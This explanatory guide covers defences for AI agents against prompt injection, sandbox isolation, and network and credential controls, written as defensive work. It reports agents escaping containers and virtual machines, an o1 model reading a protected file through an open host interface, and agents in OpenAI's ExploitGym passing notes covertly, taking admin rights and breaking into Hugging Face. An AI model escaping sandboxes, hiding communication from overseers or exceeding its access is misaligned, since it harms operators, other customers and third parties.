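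Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and simpler designs with GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases that they found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. The task rates are unweighted averages over the four settings, measured without attacks.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| All tool results hidden from the planner | 0 | 47% |
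| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, which is an ordinary agent under the same checks. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. A stronger model reduced this loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

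The zeros depend partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the results show that the checks work when the labels are right. A builder has no such list of attacks, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an injection through.

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2026 with newer models and let a person approve any call that failed a check. They also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the results with GPT-5:

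| Design | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

With GPT-5, the protected agents completed more tasks than the ordinary one. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded, but they assume the person would reject every harmful call.

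The most recent results for CaMeL come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), which split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases per model and configuration. It set no security policies, so the tests covered only CaMeL's control over which actions the agents took. Running CaMeL inside each agent cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1, from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1.5% to zero with Claude Fable 5.

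GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish general robustness, because adaptive attackers have had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition. AgentDojo's stock attacks can no longer show how much protection CaMeL adds to the best models, though the benchmark's tasks are still useful for measuring CaMeL's drawbacks.

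On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL still lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the program's steps were fixed before any data came in. The exact format of every tool's output also had to be added to the tool descriptions, because the privileged model must write code to process outputs it has not read.

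### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL and FIDES limit which actions untrusted text can cause, but they do not make the text true or prevent it from distorting what the quarantined model extracts. The supplier can still get a false amount into client A's ledger. If an instruction in one of several emails makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, the planner will send that summary to the right person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which injected text makes the model hide confidential information in a legitimate reply, in characters that don't appear on screen. The permitted-flow rule can catch this if the reply contains data that its recipient may not read, but a fixed plan without labels cannot.

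Untrusted data can also affect which of a program's existing steps run. If a program pays invoices marked "urgent" at once and queues the rest, a supplier can get paid immediately by writing "urgent" on an invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It matters more in long programs with many branches, such as those in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that system, the privileged model writes the whole plan, including loops and branches, before the quarantined model processes the first screenshot.

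Choices of this kind can leak information too. FIDES provides explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full non-interference. Explicit secrecy stops confidential data from being copied to the wrong place but not from influencing which tools the agent calls, so someone who can watch the sequence of calls may learn a little about the data. Costa and colleagues accept this because full non-interference would bar the agent from almost any outwardly visible call after it had read something confidential. CaMeL's interpreter has a related flaw, which Garby, Gordon and Sands reported in 2026. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition.

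All these guarantees assume that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' own code are trustworthy. If an accountant pastes a supplier's email into the request, the system treats the supplier's words as part of that trusted request.

### When one agent instructs another

Data can also become instructions as it passes between agents, even if the user makes no mistake. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. When they planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, the notification agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

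The coordinator and the database agent had followed the same programs they would have without the attack. The protection failed when the coordinator put the summary in the sentence telling the notification agent what to do. The notification agent's privileged model treats that sentence as its user's request, so text that one agent had handled as data became an instruction to the next. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the larger test succeeded this way.

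Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this problem affects any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and an agent can pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. In every such hierarchy, some ordinary request will put untrusted data into an agent's instructions, so securing each agent separately is not enough.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner cannot read the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they pass from agent to agent. No attack succeeded against this version with any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

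### When the data contains the instructions

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. When an agent is buying something, the checkout page may tell it to log in, and it may then need a code that the shop has just emailed. The user never mentioned these steps, so a program written from the request alone may not include them.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks of this kind, in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires new steps along the way and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%, but 38% of the attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which starts from a plan and lets a validator approve departures from it, completed 30% with GPT-4o, and 0.8% of the attacks succeeded.

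CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence of how often this problem occurs, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need what CaMeL forbids. They count 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Costa and colleagues count more broadly, including any task whose correct calls or answer depend on the data, and their percentages imply about 20. Many of those are banking tasks in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES deliberately blocks.

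Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of their tasks, while 9% of attacks succeeded. That attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that can do little damage, but it is too high for protecting client B's ledger, because a supplier whose attack fails in one invoice can send another.

Labels cannot resolve these cases either. A letter giving a supplier's new bank details may be an instruction the accountant wants the agent to follow, or it may be attempted fraud. Either way, it is untrusted text that would change where money goes, so someone has to confirm the change by another route.

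### The designers' replies on usability and cost

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to these designs. An ordinary agent reaches 84% when nobody has to approve its actions, but real products often ask before running code or changing files. They say a fair comparison would measure how much work each agent can finish for a given amount of human attention. Labels help by that measure because the agent has to ask only when a check fails. Fewer requests should also make people less likely to approve everything out of habit.

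Prudentia further reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user overlooks a planted line in the email, the trusted-action rule no longer stops the agent from acting on it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these approval screens to future work.

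The policies are also a burden because users must write and maintain them. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper on this requirement, along with its statement, "No, prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". He doubts that most people can manage the policies well and hopes for good default settings.

Cost and speed depend on the design. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o at 0.4 to 1.1 US cents for an ordinary agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. They had not tried to reduce these costs. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, though the comparison used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles. The CaMeL paper proposes using a smaller model to read untrusted text, which would be cheaper and could run on the user's own computer.

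Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer the usability objection by matching the pattern to the job. They expect a fixed plan to reduce an email and calendar assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the user's request usually determines the steps. Entering invoices is similar, so the accounting firm could run that job under CaMeL. If the request is to deal with whatever has arrived in the inbox, the steps depend on the emails, so the firm could instead use an agent that reads freely and drafts replies and ledger entries but has no tool to send or post them.

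## Run the agent's code in a sandbox

An agent with no email tool can still send email if it can write a program and run it on a machine with a network connection. Many agents run programs they have written, because a short script is often the easiest way to add up a column of figures or convert a file. The harness can inspect a script before running it, but nobody can reliably predict everything a program will do from its text. A sandbox instead limits what the program can reach while it runs.

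### One file request at four levels of isolation

A program opens files, uses the network and starts other programs by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that takes over the kernel can read everything on the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles the system calls and how much of that software the program shares with the host, the machine running the sandbox.

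Suppose the accounting agent writes a script to total client A's invoices. The supplier's planted text has misled the model, so the script also tries to open client B's ledger. Without a sandbox, the script runs under the accountant's login. The host's kernel checks the accountant's permissions, which cover the ledger, and returns its contents.

The lightest sandbox is a set of extra rules that the kernel applies to one running program. The script's request reaches the same kernel as before, but the rules allow only client A's folder, so the kernel refuses. An early version, the Unix command chroot, dates from 1979. According to course notes from Rutgers University, chroot changed which files a program could see but didn't restrict its privileges or system calls, and a program with administrator rights could get out. Modern rules cover much more, and they also apply to any programs the script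 starts, an advantage that NVIDIA's security testers stress. The script still shares the kernel, and everything else the rules don't restrict, with the machine's other programs.

A container restricts what the script can see and use on the machine. The course notes *Container Security* list the Linux features involved: namespaces give the container its own files, network and list of running programs, control groups limit its use of memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp blocks dangerous system calls. When the script tries to open client B's ledger, the kernel searches only the container's files and doesn't find it. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose every container on the machine. MITRE, a US research organisation, considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel usually has more places to attack than the software that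 separates virtual machines.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program without special control of the machine. It receives the script's request, looks in its own record of the container's files and reports that the ledger does not exist. For some operations it needs help from the host's kernel, but it uses only a small set of system calls to get it. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach.

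A microVM gives the script its own operating system kernel, running on virtual hardware. Amazon's Firecracker creates microVMs using the host's hypervisor, the software that divides the processor and memory among virtual machines. When the script tries to open client B's ledger, the microVM's kernel searches a virtual disk that doesn't contain it. To read a file that is on the disk, the kernel sends a request to the virtual disk, and Firecracker fetches the data from the host. Even if the script took over the microVM's kernel, it would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the few virtual devices or the hardware to escape the microVM.

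| Isolation | What answers the file request | What the script still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The host's kernel, after checking the rules | The kernel and anything the rules omit |
| Container | The host's kernel, looking only in the container's files | The kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | The host's kernel, through a small set of calls |
| MicroVM | The microVM's kernel | The hypervisor, virtual devices and hardware |

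None of these levels separates clients whose data sits inside the same sandbox, which is how NemoClaw exposed one user's secret to another.

### What the stronger levels cost

Rules on a process add almost no delay, and a container starts about as quickly as an ordinary program. MicroVMs add only a little more overhead. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon reported that a microVM could start running an application in less than 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of extra memory. One host could start up to 150 microVMs per second. QEMU, a general-purpose program for running virtual machines, added about 131 MB to each virtual machine. The memory figures exclude what the operating system and the application use inside the virtual machine, which can be far larger for an agent with a full set of programming tools.

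gVisor adds its delay to each system call. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured it in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019). Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, reading small files took 11 times as long, and opening and closing files took 216 times as long in the worst arrangement. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the last figure is out of date, but the pattern still helps a builder choose. A script that reads one spreadsheet will hardly slow down, while a job that compiles a large program and opens thousands of files may.

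A language model often takes several seconds to produce its next step, so saving an eighth of a second at the start of a session is a weak reason to choose a plain container. A better reason is that containers run almost anywhere, while microVMs need hardware support that some rented servers do not offer. Large cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, but much of the open-source software for agents relies on standard containers. Builders can often keep their container tools and still get a stronger boundary. Kata Containers, for example, starts each container inside its own small virtual machine, and Northflank, a hosting company, uses it as its main form of isolation.

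### Choosing the settings

The builder chooses the level of isolation first, because it is hard to change later and the other settings depend on it. Process-level rules may be enough for an agent that edits a few unimportant files on a personal laptop. A service that runs code for many customers has more to lose from one flaw in a shared kernel, so a separate microVM for each session is a better starting point.

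The next choice is which folders the script may write to. The consultancy Xebia gives an example of a hardened container in which every file is read-only except for a 64 MB temporary folder. The accounting agent could take client A's invoices as read-only input and write the totals to the temporary folder. Xebia's settings also prevent the container from directly running a program stored in that folder. This gives limited protection against an agent's code, because an interpreter such as Python can still read a script from the folder and run it.

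Files that other software will later run need particular care. If the script can change the harness's settings or a program that starts when the accountant logs in, that software can later carry out the script's instructions outside the sandbox, without the script having to break the isolation. For the same reason, the harness should run outside the sandbox, or at least where the agent's code cannot edit it. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommended separating the agent's execution environment from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

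The builder should then run the script as an ordinary user, since totaling invoices requires no administrator rights. Linux divides those rights into separate permissions, and Xebia's example removes all of them, prevents the program from gaining new ones and filters its system calls. If a legitimate task fails under these settings, the builder can restore only the permission it needs. Restoring all of them is quicker but is a common reason sandboxes barely restrict anything.

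Without resource limits, a faulty script running for client A could slow down or stop client B's work, even if it never reads B's data. Xebia's container is limited to 256 MB of memory, one processor and 100 processes. A coding agent will often need more, and any agent also needs a time limit.

The last step is to destroy the whole sandbox, which removes files, programs still running in the background and any tools the script altered. The next session starts from an image, a saved copy of the files a sandbox begins with. Xebia identifies the image by a cryptographic fingerprint, so a changed image cannot take its place unnoticed. If something suspicious happened, the operator can save a copy of the sandbox for investigators before destroying it, but no later session should reuse that copy.

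### Sandboxes that users must turn on

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 guide for the security company Sophos, McKerchar found that most agent harnesses came with some form of sandbox but often left it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have the operating system restrict its access to files and network connections, but the user had to enable this with a command. OpenClaw ran without a sandbox by default but could put each session's tool calls in a separate container, which its documentation described as "not a perfect security boundary".

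Vendors change such defaults between releases, so an administrator should check and test the installed version. One test is to place a harmless file outside the permitted folder and ask the agent to run a script that reads it. If the script prints the file's contents, the sandbox is off or its rules are too loose. The test should use a script because a harness may apply its rules to the built-in file tool but not to programs the agent runs, or the reverse.

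McKerchar recommends running agents on a remote service where possible, because that separates them from the user's programs and files with less configuration. The remote service needs its own checks, since several customers may share it.

### A benchmark of weak containers

Whether a sandbox contains an agent depends on the agent's model as well as on the sandbox software. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public measurements. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, was built at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford and contains 18 tasks. In each task, an agent can run commands inside a container and must read a file on the host machine. The agent is told that it has to escape but not what weakness the container has.

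The researchers deliberately put a weakness in every container. Eight contain only configuration mistakes, such as an unnecessary privilege. The other ten contain a publicly known flaw in the kernel or in software that manages containers. A security specialist rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and the six easiest, at levels 1 and 2, all involve only configuration mistakes.

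UK AISI's account of the project explains that each container ran inside a hardened virtual machine to protect the researchers' own systems if a model escaped. During development, models twice logged into the virtual machine with default credentials left over from its setup, instead of exploiting the container's intended weakness. The researchers then turned off password logins and replaced the default key.

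Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the configuration mistakes and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, but neither completed a task at level 4 or 5. Marchand and colleagues give Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 49% in their main results and 56% in a later update. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many of them.

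The update added models released within two months of the paper's first publication, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task. The earlier figure of 56% is a share of individual attempts. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so its comparable rate was about 84% if it made all 90 attempts. It also had 40 times the budget. Still, less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5, the best model could complete every task that all models had failed in the first round.

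All 14 failures ended with the sandbox unresponsive, usually because the agent had crashed it while trying to get out. The benchmark counts these as failures because a crash would attract attention and end the attack. On a shared service, though, an agent in an ordinary container that crashes the host's kernel stops every other customer's session on that machine, while an agent in a microVM that crashes its own kernel normally ends only its own session.

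A low score can also have causes other than a strong container. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before it had used its budget, and it often objected that it lacked authorisation. If an operator tests a sandbox with a model that gives up easily, the result may reflect the model's behaviour more than the sandbox's strength.

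### Misconfigured and hardened containers compared

SandboxEscapeBench has no task with a correctly configured and patched container, so it cannot show whether good settings help. The security company Escape included two such containers in a smaller test in December 2026. Escape's Arnaud Fanthomme describes the test in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026). Nine of the eleven containers each had a configuration mistake. Escape had hardened the other two, one using the standard container software and the other gVisor. Four Claude models made 63 attempts in all, with a budget of $2 each.

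| | SandboxEscapeBench | Escape's test |
|---|---|---|
| Containers with a deliberate weakness | 18 | 9 |
| Hardened containers | 0 | 2 |
| Budget per attempt | 2.5 million tokens, later 100 million | $2 |
| Best result against weak containers | At least one escape from every container | Escape from all nine |
| Result against hardened containers | Not tested | No escapes |

Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five, and each escape took less than four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either hardened container. The prompt was the same every time, so the differences in results between containers came from their settings and software.

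The evidence for the hardened containers is encouraging but limited. The 63 attempts covered eleven containers, or about six each. A model that could escape from a hardened container one time in three would still fail six times in a row about 9% of the time. When the stronger models could not solve a container, they gave up after trying only 7 to 22 things, and the $2 budget ruled out a long search. The company Escape also sells security services, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat the test.

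### Weak configuration and weak mechanism

The two tests support a distinction between weak configurations and weak mechanisms, which need different fixes when a sandbox fails. With a weak configuration, the sandbox works as its operator set it up, but the settings give the agent access it should not have. The operator can fix this by correcting the settings. With a weak mechanism, a flaw in the software that enforces the boundary lets the agent get out even though the settings are right. The operator can install the repaired software, expose less of it to the agent, or add another barrier around it.

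In Escape's test, correcting the settings was enough to stop every model within the budget. The same fix applies to the eight configuration tasks in SandboxEscapeBench. Such mistakes are common in tools that developers build quickly, and a team can check for many of them automatically before each release. For the ten tasks with known flaws, the remedy is to install updates promptly. Patches for those flaws already exist, so Mythos Preview's success against them is evidence of the danger of running old software, but little evidence of how a fully updated container would fare.

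A stronger isolation mechanism does not correct a bad configuration. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company's own isolation product blocked 16 of the 18 tasks outright. One of the other two involved a folder that the operator had wrongly connected to the container. Edera has an obvious interest in the result, but no isolation product can distinguish a folder shared by mistake from one shared on purpose. The accounting firm would have the same problem if it connected client B's folder to client A's microVM.

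Good settings can also make a flaw in the isolation mechanism harder to reach. Fanthomme describes a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years before the technology company Tencent found it with the help of an AI system. In one configuration, it let a virtual machine interfere with the host. Tencent tested five versions of Linux, and on four of them ordinary users could reach the flaw only because the access rights on a device were too loose. Tighter rights would have kept those users from reaching it, even before anyone knew it existed.

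The models in both tests had instructions to escape, so the results measure ability, not how often an agent would try. Agents have sometimes looked for a way out without such an instruction. Marchand and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI reported in 2024. During a security exercise, OpenAI's o1 model found a control interface that the operators had left open on the host and used it to read a protected file. The barrier failed because of how the host was configured, and an operator can close such an interface without knowing why a model might look for it.

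### How much to trust a hypervisor

The NCSC has long advised against relying on a container alone. In guidance from 2022 and 2024, summarised by Marchand and colleagues, it considered the kernel separation of a standard container generally too weak to serve as a strong boundary by itself. It recommended a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges. An agent would then have to escape both the container and the virtual machine, and a mistake in the container's settings would not by itself expose the host.

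Neither test checked the outer half of that advice. SandboxEscapeBench excluded hypervisor attacks and unreported flaws, and Escape tested only containers. The best public evidence on virtual machines comes from an informal experiment by the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. Before the third escape, Dinaburg had updated the host and rebuilt the virtualisation software from its latest source code.

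The first two escapes relied on flaws that were already public, so faster updates could have stopped them. The third combined four flaws. Three were unknown until the model found them, so they had no fix. The fourth had a fix that had not yet reached Dinaburg's version of Linux, and installing it would have removed only that flaw from the chain. The model worked for hours with little guidance, much longer than a $2 budget would allow. Schneier (2026) introduced the findings in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* by saying that containing an agent this way "won't work".

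That verdict is too broad for most agents. Dinaburg used one developer's computer with an older version of Linux, and a model unusually good at finding flaws. The virtual machine was also general-purpose and exposed far more software to the agent than a microVM needs to. According to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), Firecracker provided some containment in this work, though vulnerabilities remained. A small hypervisor interface therefore seems to help, but nobody has published enough trials to show how often a current microVM would contain such a model.

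Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 calls for every agent to run in a sandbox. The NCSC warns that agents may find flaws in the sandbox itself, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Its four-level scale for isolating computing work runs from no separation to dedicated hardware. For particularly dangerous work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected environment with all tools and information downloaded beforehand.

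The accounting firm could reasonably run each session in a hardened container inside its own microVM. The supplier would have to mislead the model and then get it to break out of both the container and the microVM, using only text in an invoice. The firm still has to install updates quickly, because the benchmark shows how soon a model can exploit a known flaw. A company that uses an agent to search for security flaws should run it on a separate physical machine that holds no customer data, because such an agent may be able to escape a virtual machine.

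Isolation from the host also leaves the code's network access unrestricted. Red Hat (2026) tested coding agents in virtual machines and under a separate set of network rules. It explains that the virtual machine contains attacks on the kernel but does not filter traffic. The accounting agent's script could therefore stay inside its microVM, never touch client B's ledger, and still upload client A's invoices to a stranger.

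## Limit the network access, credentials and files that cross the sandbox boundary

A completely sealed sandbox would stop the script from uploading client A's invoices, but it would also stop the script from receiving the invoices or returning the totals to the accountant. Many jobs also need a network service and a credential for it, such as a password or an access token. In several of the best-documented escapes of 2026, agents got out through an opening that the operator had made on purpose.

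### Refuse all connections, then list the exceptions

The safest starting rule is to block all outgoing traffic from the sandbox. The script can still total invoices if the firm puts the libraries it needs in the sandbox image beforehand. The harness needs to reach the model provider, but it runs outside the sandbox, so the rule doesn't block it.

The opposite rule allows everything except known dangers, so it fails as soon as its author forgets one. The security company Pillar found this weakness in Antigravity, a coding tool from Google. The tool's sandbox for Apple computers allowed any system feature that its rules did not forbid, and some of those features could run code outside the sandbox (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*).

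Suppose the script also has to look up a supplier's account code in the firm's online ledger. The firm then needs one exception, which it can enforce with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic. The sandbox can connect only to the proxy. When the script requests a connection to the ledger service, the proxy checks the service's name against a list of allowed destinations, looks up its network address and opens the connection. It refuses any name not on the list and logs the attempt. The list is also outside the sandbox, so the script can't edit it.

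The proxy should do the address lookup itself, because a query to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, is also a message that leaves the machine. On 20 September 2026, a gap in DNS filtering let an OpenAI research model send questions to an outside chatbot during training. The model was working on an ordinary search task, and nobody had asked it to test the network's defences. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

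### When an allowed destination passes data on

A list of allowed destinations limits where the script can send data first, but not what it sends or where the data goes next. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can identify the site the script is contacting but can't read the content. If the list includes a large file-sharing site, the script can upload client A's invoices to a stranger's account there. Allowing only downloads doesn't fully solve this, because the script can put data in the address of a page it requests. The firm can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and check the account and the operation, or leave such sites off the list.

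An allowed server may also forward data without its owner's knowledge. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). The flaw was in the handling of digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. It let an approved server pass data from the sandbox to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so the filter detected only permitted traffic.

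Vercel had no patch on 13 October and, according to AIR, did not yet know how it would fix the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it but could not rule it out. Until Vercel releases a patch, customers can turn off network access or keep anything sensitive out of the sandbox.

A builder can write the problem down as a set. Let *A* be the destinations on the list, and let D(*a*) be everything that destination *a* can be induced to contact. The script can then send data to any destination in

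E = *A* ∪ ⋃ D(*a*), for all *a* in *A*,

and further still if those destinations forward requests in turn. Builders tend to review *A* and forget D(*a*). A ledger service that only answers requests and never starts a connection adds nothing beyond itself. A service that fetches files from the internet on request may add the whole internet.

### The package service in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a service of the second kind in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Its sandboxes had no direct internet access, but to let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service that could download from the internet.

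OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. An agent left a note in the package service asking for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, which let them exchange messages between sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Later that month, agents got the service to contact the internet for them, and in June they gained administrator rights over it.

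Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about, withdrew a shared credential and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

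The first repair failed because it fixed particular flaws but still let the sandboxes reach the package service, which could reach the internet. One more unknown flaw was enough to defeat it. On 20 July, OpenAI began a broader repair, first blocking the sandboxes' access to the package service and then removing the service from that environment.

According to the full report, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the package service, which the network rule allowed as an exception. The isolation had therefore partly failed, which complicates The Stack's earlier account, based on OpenAI's early disclosures, that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.

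*Agent Sandboxing*, a post by the agent software company OpenHands, calls providing a package proxy "A reasonable engineering decision. A wrong one." That is too harsh on package proxies in general, which are still much safer than open internet access. A safer proxy would serve a fixed set of packages and have no internet connection, so that D(*a*) is empty. Staff could check new packages and add them from outside.

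An invoice agent is less likely to go that far. OpenAI had turned off many of its product safeguards for these tests, and the model that did most of the damage had been trained to be persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a supplier who manages to steer an invoice agent could exploit the same kind of weakness, whatever the agent would do on its own.

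The message board also matters for customer data, because a shared service like this one breaks non-interference between two clients' sandboxes even if neither can reach the internet. At OpenAI, restricting the kinds of request did not close the channel, because agents found another part of the service where they could leave messages. A builder should either make shared services strictly read-only or give each client a separate copy.

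### Keep credentials outside the sandbox

A script that can read a credential can copy it, and a copy may work from anywhere until it expires. Storing credentials in common places such as a settings file or an environment variable (a value that a program receives when it starts) doesn't protect them, because the agent's code can read those places. On rented cloud machines, the builder should also block the internal address from which programs can request the machine's own credentials.

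A credential broker lets the script use a service without holding the credential. For the ledger lookup, it could work like this:

1. The accountant opens client A's file, and the harness tells the broker which user and client the session is for.
2. The script asks the proxy for the supplier's account code and sends no credential.
3. The broker checks that this session may make this kind of request to this service.
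4. It obtains a token that can only read client A's account codes and expires after a few minutes.
5. It attaches the token to the request, sends it to the ledger service and removes any trace of the token from the reply.

The last step is necessary because some services repeat parts of a request in their answer.

The broker prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the planted instruction makes the script request client A's entire list of account codes, the broker will attach a valid token, because the token permits that request. The broker can also obtain credentials for every client, which makes it a valuable target, so it should run on a machine that agents' code can reach only through this narrow interface.

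OpenAI's incident shows the danger of broad credentials. Many research sandboxes used the same credential for the package service, and agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator rights. If each job had used its own narrow credential, OpenAI could have traced a request to one job and cut that job off, though agents might still have been able to exploit the flaw.

How long a credential stays valid also matters. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that the package service used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model found leftover key material in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft, so only routine replacement of the key could have made the leftover material useless in time.

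A broker cannot protect credentials that other people have already exposed. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set and used some of them in the attack. A sandbox without internet access would have kept the agents from finding or using those credentials.

Services behind a sandbox need the same narrow permissions. In February 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company, found an attack that started with a Word document, escaped the sandbox in Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reached the Azure cloud systems behind it. Microsoft patched the flaw by mid-March, and the researchers presented their findings in August.

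Joe Hladik, who leads the lab that discovered the flaw, estimates in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) that an attacker could have taken control of hundreds or thousands of users' files within a customer organisation, or more. The damage from such an escape depends on which requests from the sandbox the systems behind it will carry out. If they accept requests only for the current user's open documents, an escape exposes much less.

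### Files that trusted programs later run

A file can carry an attack out of the sandbox after the agent has finished. Pillar's researchers tested Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, which are coding agents that work in a project folder on a developer's computer. The agents' sandboxes generally protect the machine outside the project folder but let the agents change files inside it. But a project folder contains settings that determine what other programs run, for example when the developer opens the project or tests the code.

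In four of Pillar's seven findings, the agent stayed within its rules when it changed a file of this kind. The protection failed because a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran whatever the file specified.

Two other findings involved different handovers. In the first, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker, a program on the same computer that starts containers with wide privileges of its own, and Docker would do things the sandbox did not allow the agent to do. In the second, Codex let one command skip approval because its name was on a safe list, although some of the command's options were unsafe. The seventh finding was that Antigravity's list of forbidden system features was incomplete.

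Pillar says the developers have fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get the user to trust a project containing planted instructions. Those conditions do make an attack harder, but coding agents routinely read other people's projects. Pillar has an interest in the subject because it sells a product that monitors these handovers, but the vendors' fixes and replies support its findings.

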